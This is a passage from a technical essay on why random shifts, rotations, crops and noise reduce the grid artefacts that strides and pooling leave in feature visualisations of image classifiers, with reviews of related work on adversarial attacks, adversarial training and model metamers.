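Removing the finer grids may account for most of the improvement in the picture. Three layers with filter width 3 and stride 2 gave path counts of 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4 and 1, repeating every 8 pixels. The quarter-stride rule sets T to 2 here, and averaging each pair of neighbouring counts gives values between 2.5 and 4. In two dimensions, the best-connected pixel then has 2.6 times as many paths as the worst-connected one, compared with 25 times before. With T = 8, every pixel has the same average, 3.375 per axis.

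### A channel objective keeps its sharpness

The derivation so far shows only that the grid fades. The picture may also blur, depending on whether the feature's gradient stays fixed to the network, like p, or moves with the image, like q. For a channel objective, the gradient moves with the image if the shifts cover all alignments.

In the row of pixels, the filter with a stride of 2 produces outputs starting at pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on. After a one-pixel shift, its outputs start at the odd-numbered pixels. Together, the two sets contain every output the filter would produce at stride 1. Averaging the channel's mean response with and without the shift therefore gives the filter's mean response at stride 1, where all interior pixels have equal influence.

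The argument extends to a whole network. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, wanted a prediction for every pixel from networks that produce only a coarse grid of outputs. If the total stride is f, one can run the network on f² shifted copies of the image and interlace the results. The paper explains that a single run of a modified network gives identical numbers. To build it, one sets the stride of a layer to 1 and spreads out the filter of the next layer by inserting zeros. After a stride of 2, the weights w0, w1, w2 become

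```
w0  0  w1  0  w2
```

because the outputs that this filter should combine are now two places apart instead of one. One repeats this layer by layer until no subsampling remains. Zhang mentions the same construction, known as dilated convolution, as a way to evaluate networks densely. It also works for max pooling, which separates into pooling at every position and subsampling.

Jitter over all alignments within the total stride thus optimises the channel's mean response in a network without subsampling, apart from border effects. This network has the same weights as the original, and each unit applies the same function to its receptive field, including every ReLU and maximum, but there is a unit centred on every pixel instead of every eighth or thirty-second one. An edge anywhere in the image excites the unit at the right position as strongly as before, so softening the edge does not improve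 the objective. As Shelhamer and colleagues point out, the spread-out filters also have no access to finer detail than they had in the original design.

Jitter can produce crisper pictures even though it interpolates, because it interpolates between the positions at which the network samples the image, and the image itself stays sharp. Once the shifts cover the total stride, a wider range adds no new alignments between the image and those positions. The default layer in DeepDream has a total stride of 16, so the 65 shifts DeepDream uses produce each alignment four times and one of them a fifth time.

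### What remains after averaging

A network without subsampling can still respond to fine stripes, and jitter then does not remove them. In the linear example, the stripes gained as much at one alignment as they lost at the other, so on average the optimiser had no reason to add them. A ReLU can break this balance. Suppose the outputs are just above zero at the favourable alignment and just below zero at the other. The ReLU then blocks the gradient at the unfavourable alignment, and the average becomes

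```
favourable alignment       2    1    2    1
unfavourable alignment     0    0    0    0
average                    1    0.5  1    0.5
```

The stripes continue to grow, at half the speed. In this case the filter responds to them, so they are no longer just a product of the sampling grid. Only a change in the weights or a penalty on high frequencies would stop them.

Max pooling also still distributes the gradient somewhat unevenly under random shifts. Suppose a row of activations repeats 3, 2, 1, 0 and is pooled in windows of two. With windows (3, 2) and (1, 0), the gradient goes to the 3 and the 1. After a shift of one position, the windows are (0, 3) and (2, 1), and it goes to the 3 and the 2. On average, the four positions receive 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, instead of 1, 0, 1 and 0 without the shift. Jitter spreads the gradient over more positions, but a local maximum still receives gradient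 from every window that contains it, while a local minimum receives none. In VGG-16, where pooling is the only source of a grid pattern, random shifts can remove only the part of this unevenness that depends on where the windows fall.

All of this assumes that the sampling grid stays in one place. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) presents a subsampling method called APS, which produces the same subsampled values for a shifted image as for the original. Classifiers that use APS gave the same prediction for shifted images in 100% of cases. The gradient of such a network can still be uneven, but the sampling positions follow the image, so the unevenness would follow it too. Jitter would then leave the grid pattern in place, because the pattern would belong to q.

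### A unit at a fixed position

The result is reversed for a linear unit at a fixed position. Its gradient consists of the filter's weights, and these stay where they are however the image moves. The whole gradient belongs to p, and averaging blurs the feature exactly as much as it blurs a grid. For an edge detector, the averaged gradients are

```
no jitter          −1     0     1
T = 2            −0.5  −0.5   0.5   0.5
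T = 3           −0.33 −0.33   0     0.33   0.33
```

The sharp edge becomes a gradual one, and its peak falls to a third at T = 3. Fine patterns weaken more. A filter with the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 detects stripes two pixels apart, and averaging over two shifts reduces these weights to 0.5, 0, 0, 0, −0.5. The gradient no longer contains the stripes the unit detects, so a jittered picture can understate a fixed unit's preference for fine detail.

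Units deep in a real network probably fall between these two cases. If a small edge moves by a few pixels, a neighbouring unit in an early layer responds to it, and the gradient that flows back through this neighbour moves with the edge. But the later layers apply fixed weights to these early units, which depend on their position relative to the chosen unit. Small details should therefore remain fairly sharp while their arrangement over longer distances becomes blurred.

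The effect of random shifts depends on their size relative to the receptive field. In AlexNet's last pooling layer, T = 8 moves the image by at most 7 pixels within a receptive field 195 pixels wide. The offsets in DeepDream span 64 pixels, about a third of that width. This wider range does no harm for a channel objective, but for a unit objective, the unit must respond to the same pattern in very different places.

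### Blurring the gradient instead of moving the image

If averaging over shifts were always the same as blurring, nobody would need to shift the image at all. One could calculate a single gradient and blur it. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, make this approximation for a different purpose. They attack image classifiers whose weights they cannot see. They construct an adversarial image on a network they do have and hope that it also fools the target. To make the image less dependent on the first network, they maximise a weighted sum of that network's loss over shifted copies:

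sum over i, j of wᵢⱼ J(Sᵢⱼ x, y)

Here J is the classifier's loss for the correct label y, and i and j run from −k to k. For k = 10, the exact gradient would require 441 backward passes. Dong and colleagues assume instead that the gradient hardly changes when the image moves by a few pixels. The sum then reduces to W ∗ g(x), a convolution of one gradient with a kernel W of the weights. In the terms used above, they treat the whole gradient as p.

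For a simple one-step attack built on Inception v3, blurring the gradient raised the success rate against each of eight defended classifiers by 5.6 to 16.3 percentage points. The strongest version, built on four networks at once, succeeded against the eight defences in 82% of cases on average. Success rose with the size of the kernel up to 15 by 15 pixels and then levelled off. Kernels that give less weight to larger shifts did better than a uniform one in nearly every comparison. For the strongest single-network attack on one defence, a denoiser called HGD, the success rate was 24.1% with the uniform kernel, 35.6% with a linearly decreasing one and 38.3% with a Gaussian one.

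The justification for the approximation is weaker than these results. Dong and colleagues shifted 1,000 photographs by up to 10 pixels in each direction, averaged the loss over all photographs for each shift, and found that this average varied smoothly in four networks. This tests the loss, but the approximation is about the gradient. Averaging also hides sudden changes in the loss for individual photographs.

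More fundamentally, perfect shift-invariance, which the photographs were meant to confirm, would make blurring the wrong approximation unless the gradient was already smooth. If J(Sτ x) = J(x) for every image and every shift, differentiating both sides gives S₋τ g(Sτ x) = g(x). The gradient then moves exactly with the image, so averaging over shifts returns the original gradient without any blur.

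The approximation is exact for a linear unit at a fixed position, which is not shift-invariant. It also holds for any component of the gradient that the sampling grid imposes. It fails for a channel objective, where the feature's gradient moves with the image. It also fails when a small shift changes which ReLUs are active or which positions have the largest value in their pooling windows, since the gradient then takes a different path through the network. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* describes how this happens even with blurred subsampling. Small differences remain between an image and its shifted copy, and a ReLU can zero a value in one but keep it in the other. A linear network with blurring and global pooling would be completely shift-invariant.

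The pictures fit this analysis. Dong and colleagues' perturbations became smoother as the kernel grew, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi got crisper images from real shifts. The two experiments had different aims and neither measured sharpness, but their results differ as expected if blurring the gradient affects everything and moving the image affects mainly the grid. The attack's success is compatible with this, because it shows that smooth perturbations transfer well to defended classifiers, which they could do even if the blurred gradient were a poor estimate of the average over shifts. For activation maximisation, a blurred gradient is closer to a frequency penalty than to jitter, because it suppresses real edges along with the noise.

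### One shift at a time

Computing the full average at a total stride of 32 would take 1,024 forward and backward passes per step. Jitter uses one of each, at a single random shift, and its gradient is correct only on average. Shelhamer and colleagues note that, in training, random shifts up to the output stride make it possible to reach every patch of an image even though the output units lie on a fixed grid. A jitter run that draws a new shift at every step eventually samples all the alignments.

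The grid pattern is therefore present at full strength in every step, and weakens only because successive steps put it in different places. If the gradient stayed constant and T were 2, each step would add the two-pixel stripes with a random plus or minus sign. After N steps, their typical strength would be proportional to √N, while a feature that the network reinforces at every step would grow in proportion to N. The stripes would have about 32% of the strength they would reach in a run at a fixed position after 10 steps, 10% after 100 and 6% after 300.

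DeepDream takes only ten steps at each image size by default, so by this estimate far more of the grid remains in its pictures by chance than the 1.5% with 65 shifts. This may be one reason why Odena and colleagues found that shifting the image at every step of DeepDream weakened the artefacts but did not remove them.

Other parts of the optimiser also affect how much of the striping remains. Mahendran and Vedaldi use momentum, so each step follows a running average of recent gradients, with each gradient losing a tenth of its weight per step. If the stripes have random signs, this average keeps about 23% of their original strength, so the individual steps are much smoother too. Jitter stops the stripes from building up systematically, and a total-variation penalty shrinks the random remainder that still accumulates. This would help to explain why Olah and colleagues found the combination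 of transformations and frequency penalties so effective.

Normalising the gradient changes the objective slightly. Jovian's copy of the DeepDream code divides each gradient by its mean absolute value, and the TensorFlow tutorial divides by its standard deviation. An alignment with a weak gradient then moves the image as far as one with a strong gradient. The optimisation therefore no longer follows the exact gradient of the average response, although the displaced copies of the grid still tend to cancel.

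The same arithmetic may explain why the 50 final steps without jitter did so little visible damage in the inversion experiments. Those steps ran at a tenth of the learning rate, so they added as much of a fixed grid as five full steps at one position. The 300 jittered steps before them left a random remainder of about √300, or 17 steps' worth. At the full learning rate, the final steps would have added 50 steps' worth, all at the same alignment. This comparison is rough because it ignores the penalties and the way the optimiser adapts its learning rate.

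## Adding rotation, scaling, cropping and noise

Jitter moves every part of an image by the same amount. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from a longer recipe, which also turns and resizes the image. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each variable, on an image in the Fourier parametrisation. At every step, they put the image through six operations in this order:

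```
pad by 16 pixels
shift by up to 16 pixels
scale by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
rotate by −5, −4, ..., 4 or 5 degrees
shift again by up to 8 pixels
crop off the padding
```

### What each operation is for

The padding prevents artefacts at the edges by filling the empty strips that shifting or rotating the image would leave along its border. The final crop returns the image to its original size. Pixels near the border sometimes fall outside the crop, so they get fewer updates, as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's version of jitter.

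The first shift is ordinary jitter. Its range is wide enough to cover every alignment in layers with a total stride of up to 16, such as the middle layers of GoogLeNet, the network in the article. The scaling and rotation favour patterns that still activate the target when slightly resized and rotated.

The article gives no reason for the second shift, but adding it cancels more of the grid pattern. If the first shift has 17 equally likely offsets and the second has 9, the first leaves 1/17 of the strength of two-pixel stripes and the second leaves 1/9 of that, or about 0.7% of the original. The second shift also comes after the scaling and rotation, so any unevenness from them falls on a different part of the network's sampling grid each time.

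Lucid, the library that implements the article's techniques, also has a demonstration with a much smaller shift. It pads a 64-pixel-wide image by 2 pixels, shifts it by up to 1, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and scales it by a factor between 1/1.1 and 1.1. The rotation is the same as in the full recipe and the range of scales is about twice as wide, but both move the edge by fewer pixels because the image is small. At the edge, 32 pixels from the centre, rotation moves a point by at most 2.8 pixels and scaling by at most 3.2. In an image 224 pixels wide, the full recipe's rotation moves the edge by up to 9.8 pixels and its scaling by up to 5.6, on top of up to 24 pixels of jitter.

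The demonstration keeps Lucid's default Fourier parametrisation, but the code for the unregularised image and for the frequency penalties turns it off. Comparing these pictures therefore overstates what the transformations achieve on their own.

### Rotation and scaling as shifts that grow

Rotating an image by an angle θ around its centre moves a point at distance r by 2r sin(θ/2). Scaling by a factor s moves it by r·|s − 1|, straight towards the centre or away from it. The table gives the movement in pixels:

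| Distance from centre | Rotation by 1° | Rotation by 5° | Scaling by 2.5% | Scaling by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 7.5 |

Within a small patch, rotation and scaling act much like jitter, but they shift each patch differently. Suppose the search has covered an image with stripes that repeat every two pixels and line up with a filter of stride 2. Jittering the image by one pixel makes their contribution negative everywhere. Enlarging it by 5% instead moves the stripes by one pixel at a distance of 20 pixels from the centre, by two at 40 and by three at 60. The stripes go in and out of alignment every 40 pixels, so a single step of the search strengthens them in some places and weakens them in others. Any grid pattern that survives by chance is therefore patchy, whereas with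 jitter alone it is regular across the whole image.

Rotation and scaling can't replace jitter because, unlike jitter, neither moves the centre of the image. Within 10 pixels of the centre, 5% scaling moves a point by half a pixel at most. At 80 pixels, the five scale factors move a point by 0, 2 or 4 pixels, all multiples of 2, so scaling alone would hardly affect two-pixel stripes there, but jitter would disrupt them.

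Under a channel objective, rotation and scaling can weaken the channel's response to a feature, whereas jitter does not, because the network applies the same filter at every position. It applies each filter at only one angle and one size, so a rotated pattern usually activates the channel less than the original. Averaging over rotations therefore changes which image scores highest.

Rotation most affects patterns that are both fine and extended. For example, a channel might respond to vertical stripes 4 pixels apart over an area 40 pixels high. Rotating the stripes by 5 degrees moves their ends sideways by 1.7 pixels, nearly half the spacing, so bright stripes end up almost where the channel's filter responds to dark ones. For stripes 16 pixels apart, the same movement is only about a tenth of the spacing and has little effect. Random rotation therefore discourages extended fine patterns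 even in a network without strides or pooling, including patterns that the channel really detects.

### Interpolation is also a blur

Jitter by whole pixels copies the pixel values unchanged. After a rotation or a change of scale, most points fall between the original pixels, and the code has to calculate their values. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted mean of the nearest pixels. Along one axis, a shift by half a pixel replaces each value by

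(xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁) / 2

For a wave with k cycles per pixel, this mean has |cos πk| times the original strength. The factor is the same as for jitter over two positions, since both average two copies one pixel apart. It is zero for stripes with a period of 2 pixels and 0.71 for a period of 4. For an offset d between 0 and 1, the factor is √(1 − 4d(1 − d) sin²πk). In per cent, this leaves:

| Offset | Period 2 | Period 4 | Period 8 | Period 16 |
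|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quarter of a pixel | 50 | 79 | 94 | 99 |
| Half a pixel | 0 | 71 | 92 | 98 |

Interpolation thus suppresses pixel-level noise for a reason unrelated to robustness. Where the offset is half a pixel, two-pixel stripes never reach the network, so they cannot raise the response and the backward pass returns no gradient for them, regardless of how the network would have responded to a rotated pattern. The effect resembles that of a frequency penalty, except that the finished picture does not pass through the interpolation. Its edges therefore stay as sharp as the search made them, and any stripes already in the image remain, although interpolation stops the search from adding more.

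The blur is also uneven. After a 5% enlargement, the copy is sharp where the image has moved by a whole number of pixels and most blurred halfway between those places. These bands repeat every 20 pixels. The first jitter in the recipe moves the picture relative to the bands, and the second moves the bands relative to the network's sampling grid.

If the scaling and the rotation both interpolate by blending neighbouring pixels, the network rarely receives a sharp image, because a scale of 1 and an angle of 0 coincide in only one step out of 55, or about 47 of the 2,560 steps. *Feature Visualization* does not specify which interpolation it uses. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel, causes no blur, but it repeats some pixels and skips others, and a skipped pixel gets no gradient in that step.

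A simple experiment could separate the effect of blur from the effect of robustness to rotation. One run would rotate the image randomly, and another would shift it by random fractions of a pixel, which blurs it about as much but leaves all angles unchanged. If the second run produced an image nearly as free of noise as the first, most of the benefit of rotation would come from the blur that interpolation causes.

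### Crops and noise in MACO

Fel and colleagues use only two random operations in MACO. They first add uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every pixel, then crop a random part of the image and resize it to fit the network. They draw the crop size from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and describe the average crop as 25% of the image. The optimisation takes 256 steps, a tenth of the number in the 2017 recipe.

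MACO needs so few transformations because it fixes the strength of every frequency, so fine stripes cannot grow. But the search can still change the phases, and changing them could line up fine detail with the sampling grid. Random crops make this useless because they change the alignment and magnification at every step. If 0.25 refers to the width, crops one standard deviation below and above the mean are 15% and 35% as wide as the image. The larger crop is 2.3 times as wide as the smaller, while the scales in the 2017 recipe differ by a factor of at most 1.1.

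Cropping can also limit fine detail, and how strongly it does so depends on the image's resolution. Görgün and colleagues ran MACO on images of 224 and 1,024 pixels, resizing every crop to 224. Assuming again that 0.25 is a width, an average crop from the smaller image is 56 pixels wide and is enlarged fourfold. The finest stripes the image can hold then have a period of 8 pixels when they reach the network, so the search can hardly produce the two-pixel patterns that strided layers favour. An average crop from the larger image is 256 pixels wide and shrinks only slightly, so fine detail reaches the network nearly unchanged.

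Each crop also has to excite the target on its own. If the target is the class "tiger" and each crop covers a small part of the image, the best result comes from putting something tiger-like everywhere. This may help explain the repetitive patterns that Görgün and colleagues saw in images from MACO and from Fourier parametrisation. They made the Fourier images with MACO's crop and noise rather than the 2017 recipe, so both sets of images came from small crops. Their own method, VITAL, optimises a single image of 224 pixels with jitter. Part of the difference in repetition between VITAL and the other two methods could therefore come from the cropping.

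Additive noise works differently from all the geometric transformations. For a smooth response f and noise δ with variance σ² in each pixel, the average response is approximately

E f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + (σ²/2) · sum over i of ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

At a narrow peak, a small change in the pixels sharply reduces the response, so the second derivatives are strongly negative. Noise therefore steers the search towards broader peaks. In a linear network, the second derivatives are zero and the gradient is the same at every image, so noise would not change the grid pattern from overlapping filters.

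Noise helps because of the nonlinear parts of the network, especially max pooling. Without noise, the largest value in a pooling window receives the whole gradient, even if another value is almost as large. With noise, the second-largest value sometimes becomes the largest and receives the gradient instead. If the two values differ by one standard deviation of the noise that reaches them, and that noise is Gaussian and independent, this happens in about 24% of steps. Over many steps, the gradient spreads over both positions, which reduces some of the unevenness that jitter leaves behind.

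Noise is less effective against faint patterns that cover a large area. MACO's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.058. Suppose an image contains stripes with an amplitude of 0.02, and they perfectly match a 7 by 7 filter whose weights are all +1 or −1. The stripes add 49 × 0.02 = 0.98 to the filter's response, while the noise adds fluctuations with a standard deviation of 7 × 0.058 = 0.40. The filter can therefore still detect the stripes, even though they are much weaker than the noise in any single pixel.

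Fel and colleagues also ran MACO without the crop and the noise. Removing each one raised the logits but made the images less similar to natural ones by their measures.

### Do deeper networks need larger transformations?

Fel and colleagues call it common knowledge that deeper networks need more transformations, and larger ones. They write that Olah and colleagues needed at least a dozen for networks such as VGG, although the published recipe has six operations. In their comparison, Fel and colleagues gave the Fourier method ten transformations from Lucid, and it still did poorly on modern networks. The comparison did not test whether larger rotations or wider shifts would have succeeded.

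The sampling grid gives no reason for depth itself to require larger shifts. AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ greatly in depth, but all three reach a total stride of 32 by the end of their convolutional and pooling layers, so the same range of jitter covers every alignment. If deeper networks do need larger shifts, it may be because a network that recognises objects at many sizes and positions may also respond to noise patterns in the same way, and small transformations would then no longer separate objects from noise. Fel and colleagues instead suspect that the extra weight on low frequencies in the Fourier parametrisation stops working in very deep networks, so that high frequencies eventually come through.

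A small shift can still accompany a clear improvement in deep layers. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, reconstructed images from the activations of ResNet-50 by gradient descent. They compared plain optimisation of the pixels with a version that used Fourier parametrisation and jitter of one pixel. To judge the results, they gave the original and the reconstruction to a second network, VGG-19, and calculated the cosine similarity of its activations, which is 1 for a perfect match. The table shows the averages after each of the four stages of ResNet-50:

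| Stage | Images | Plain | With jitter and Fourier parametrisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ImageNet | 0.707 | 0.710 |
| 2 | ImageNet | 0.646 | 0.675 |
| 3 | ImageNet | 0.468 | 0.574 |
| 4 | Wild animal faces | 0.153 | 0.428 |

The benefit grows with depth, even though the shift never exceeds one pixel. Fourier parametrisation probably accounts for much of it. Jitter over three offsets leaves most of an eight-pixel grid in place, so it can do little to remove the coarser grids that deep layers add.

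### Transformations in recent methods

Several newer methods use transformations that leave every pixel in place. *Plug-In Inversion* (2022) introduced ColorShift, which multiplies each colour channel by a random number and subtracts another. Without ColorShift, picture quality depended heavily on the weight of the total-variation penalty, since a low weight left noise and a high one caused blur. With it, the weight hardly mattered, and the method worked even without the penalty. The comparison rests on example pictures, but it is informative because changing the colours cannot alter how the image lines up with the sampling grid. In a linear network, ColorShift would only rescale the gradient of each colour channel, so the improvement must come from the network's nonlinear response, as with additive noise.

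Later work applies similar transformations to CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors and give a picture and its matching caption similar ones. Inverting CLIP means searching for an image whose vector matches that of a given text. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) maximise this match while applying random affine transformations (such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale), colour jitter and Gaussian noise to the image. They reason that if an image fits a text, its altered copies should fit too. The search begins at a resolution of 64 pixels and moves to 128 after 900 steps and to 224 after 1,800. They also penalise total variation and large pixel values, so we can't tell from the pictures how much the transformations contribute.

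Kazemi and colleagues optimise several altered copies of the image at every step, while DeepDream uses one. Each step takes more computation but averages out more of the grid pattern. With one copy per step, the two-pixel stripes that remain by chance after 100 steps are about 10% as strong as in a fixed-position run. With 32 copies per step, they are about 1.8% as strong.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses 32 copies over 1,000 steps, with random colour changes, shifts and cutout (blanking out part of the image). Even ordinary CLIP produced recognisable images, but versions trained to resist adversarial examples produced images with much less high-frequency noise. Since the transformations were the same, the weights must account for the difference. The paper also argues that the network normally sees one unaltered image, so an average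 over many altered copies measures something else. Its main experiments therefore optimise the image without the copies.

The table compares the settings:

| Method | Shift | Other geometric changes | Noise and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | up to 16 pixels, then up to 8 | rotation up to 5°, scaling up to 5% | none |
| Herdt and colleagues | up to 1 pixel | none | none |
| MACO (Fel and colleagues) | through the crop | crops of 25% on average | uniform noise, ±0.1 |
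| Kazemi and colleagues | random affine | random affine | Gaussian noise, colour jitter |
| *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* | random | cutout | random colour |
| VITAL (Görgün and colleagues) | jitter at every step | none | none |

Ablations of these settings are scarce. Görgün and colleagues use jitter "to promote robustness" but do not give its size or compare runs with and without it, though they vary the network layers they match, the reference images and the penalties. Two other methods for getting images out of CLIP focus on how they construct the image. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) optimises at several resolutions, and *Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder* represents the image with a neural network whose layers handle different frequencies, so coarse structure forms before fine detail.

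## How much of the noise comes from strides

*Feature Visualization* suggests but does not show that strides and pooling are an important cause of the noise. The experiments with image generators partly support this, since they showed that a stride can put a grid pattern into a gradient. They did not show how much of the noise in a visualisation of a trained classifier's neuron comes from that grid. A network may also respond to fine patterns because of its learned weights, and it would then do so with or without strides.

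### Separating the two causes in a row of pixels

Take a blank row of pixels, all zero, and add stripes of +a and −a. The stripes can sit in two positions relative to a grid with a stride of 2. The table shows how much they raise the mean output of a layer in each position:

| Filter and layer | Better position | Other position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, stride 2, no ReLU | a | −a | 0 |
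| 1, 1, 1, stride 2, ReLU | a | 0 | a/2 |
| −1, 2, −1, stride 2, ReLU | 4a | 0 | 2a |
| −1, 2, −1, stride 1, ReLU | 2a | 2a | 2a |
| −1, 2, −1, stride 1, ReLU, then 1, 2, 1 blur and subsampling | 2a | 2a | 2a |

The average is the gain that remains when random shifts cover both alignments. Any gain above that average in the better position is due to alignment. With weights 1, 1, 1 and no ReLU, shifting removes the whole gain, as before.

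The filter −1, 2, −1 detects fine stripes. At a stride of 1, the stripes raise its response by 2a whatever their position, so jitter cannot remove them. At a stride of 2, the gain doubles when the stripes are in the better position, because the layer then samples only the places where the response is positive. The stripes therefore grow faster with the larger stride, but they would also grow without it. Blurring before the subsampling brings the gain back to 2a, which is also the average over shifts.

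Jitter, a blur before subsampling and a stride of 1 therefore all remove the same part of the noise in this example. A change in the weights can remove either part. With this distinction, we can interpret three comparisons between real networks, although the networks in each comparison differ in more than one way.

### The same strides with different weights

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but leaves its strides alone. At each training step, an algorithm looks for the small change to the image that most increases the classifier's loss, and the network then learns to classify the altered image correctly. With L for the loss, θ for the weights and δ for the change, whose length may not exceed ε, the training looks for

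min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained two ResNet-50s, one in this way and one in the ordinary way, to sort photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They then maximised single components of the penultimate layer, with no regulariser and no random transformations. Each component is the average of one channel over all positions, so this is a channel objective.

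The ordinary network produced images that looked meaningless, and many still resembled the image the search started from. The adversarially trained network produced recognisable patterns. A given component produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images, including pure noise, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the component most strongly.

The architecture, the training photographs, the objective and the search method were the same for both networks. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the comparison on the full ImageNet dataset and got nearly identical results, but the ordinary classifier there was ready-made, so its training may have differed in other ways too. They judged all the pictures by eye.

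Since the strides were identical, strides are not sufficient to produce the noise. But the experiment can't show that they played no part in the ordinary network, because adversarial training gives a network a reason to suppress grid patterns as well. For a small ε, the worst change points along the gradient of the loss, and the inner maximum is approximately

L(x, y) + ε ‖∂L/∂x‖

Training on this sum penalises long gradients. In a gradient that alternates between 2 and 1, the stripes contribute a tenth of the squared length (0.25 out of 2.5). Photographs contain little detail that fine, so the stripes do almost nothing for classification but still increase the penalty. The network can remove them by learning weights such as 1, 2, 1, whose overlaps balance. An adversarially trained network might therefore give clean pictures because it has lost its general sensitivity to fine detail, because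 its strided layers no longer leave a grid, or both.

Engstrom and colleagues visualised the penultimate layer of an ordinary VGG-16 with random jitter and rotation. They chose this network because its pictures looked best among the modern architectures they tried. The transformations improved the result, but it was still far less recognisable than the unregularised pictures from the adversarially trained ResNet-50. If alignment with the sampling grid had been the only problem, jitter should have closed most of the gap.

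However, a picture can be hard to recognise without being noisy. Olah and colleagues found that neurons in the penultimate layer of GoogLeNet produced visually appealing pictures but did not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. Some of the gap between the two networks may therefore reflect features that mean little to people, which no change to the search would fix. The two networks also differ in architecture, and only the ResNet-50 has strided convolutions.

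### Networks with less aliasing

A more direct test changes how the network subsamples. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this with AlexNet, although they studied a different kind of synthetic image. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network as a given photograph does. The search starts from noise and minimises

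‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A stands for the activations that the photograph produces and A′ for those of the synthetic image. Each search took 24,000 steps. The researchers deliberately left out regularisers, because they wanted to see what the network itself ignores. If people cannot recognise the metamer of a bear photograph, the network has discarded differences that matter to human vision.

Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories and tested them on people online. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and then chose one of 16 icons, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. People had recognised about 89% of natural photographs in an earlier laboratory version, and the online participants did at least as well. With metamers from ten ordinary networks, people's accuracy declined from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last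 stages. The networks still classified these metamers as they did the original photographs.

LowpassAlexNet, the version of AlexNet with reduced aliasing, applies a fixed low-pass filter before each subsampling step, much as Zhang's BlurPool does. The filter replaces the maximum in the pooling layers. The change therefore addresses both the uneven overlap and the way max pooling routes the gradient unevenly.

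Metamers from the intermediate stages of this network were much easier to recognise, but those from its final stages showed little improvement. Other networks also recognised its intermediate metamers better than those of the standard AlexNet. The formal comparison was with VOneAlexNet, an AlexNet whose first block imitates the primary visual cortex. The two networks resisted adversarial examples about equally well, yet people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often (F(1,19) = 71.7, p < 0.0001), by a margin that depended on the stage. So reducing aliasing has an effect that resistance to adversarial examples doesn't account for. An earlier conference paper, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, had found that reducing aliasing from pooling also made metamers of networks for sound more recognisable, except in the deepest layers.

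The reason is easy to see in a row of pixels. A layer that keeps every second value turns both of these rows into 1 1 1:

```
white      1 1 1 1 1 1
striped    1 0 1 0 1 0
```

The striped row is therefore a metamer of the white one. With a 1, 2, 1 blur before subsampling, the white row still gives 1 1 1, but the striped row gives 0.5 0.5 0.5, so the search can no longer use fine stripes in place of a bright area.

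Feather and colleagues also tested five adversarially trained networks based on ResNet-50 and AlexNet, and people recognised the metamers of all five significantly more often than those of the ordinary versions. Recognition improved even at the deep stages, though people still recognised those metamers less well than photographs. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) sums up these results by saying that adversarial training yielded the most improvement. But the comparison with reduced aliasing is indirect, because Feather and colleagues tested the two changes in separate experiments with different participants.

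Random changes of the same size during training did not bring this benefit. They would do little against stripes because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a random change of length ε typically moves it by only about ε/388 along any one pattern (388 is the square root of 150,528). An adversarial change can move the image by the full ε along the pattern to which the network is most sensitive. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help either.

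Feather and colleagues also tested whether smoothness alone would make metamers recognisable. They made metamers of an ordinary AlexNet using Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties on total variation and extreme pixel values. People recognised these metamers more often than the unregularised ones, but less often than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet. The total-variation penalty suppresses fine noise from any source, including strides, so fine noise can explain only part of why the ordinary metamers are unrecognisable. However, the penalised images also matched the photograph's activations less closely, which weakens the test.

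Results from metamers do not carry over directly to activation maximisation. A metamer can keep noise from its starting image because that noise barely affects the network's responses, while activation maximisation adds noise that raises the response. Aliasing can contribute to both, since the stripes that replace a white area in a metamer would also excite a unit that detects white areas. But sensitivity to fine detail at every alignment would show up mainly in activation maximisation, and LowpassAlexNet could still have this sensitivity. In the last row of the first table, for example, the blur leaves a gain of 2a for the stripes wherever they are.

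Later work on metamers suggests that much of the problem is specific to individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that the metamers of late layers in single networks are unrecognisable. When the search matched the activations of several convolutional networks, switching between them every few steps, it could produce natural-looking, recognisable images even for late layers. The switching works like jitter, but changes the network instead of the position, and it favours patterns that all the networks share. A grid that depended only on the architecture would survive a switch between networks with the same strides, so the improvement suggests that the weights matter. Strides may still contribute, because a filter's weights determine whether it strengthens or weakens the pixels with more overlap, so the grid patterns of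 different networks would partly cancel too.

### The frequency spectrum of vision transformers

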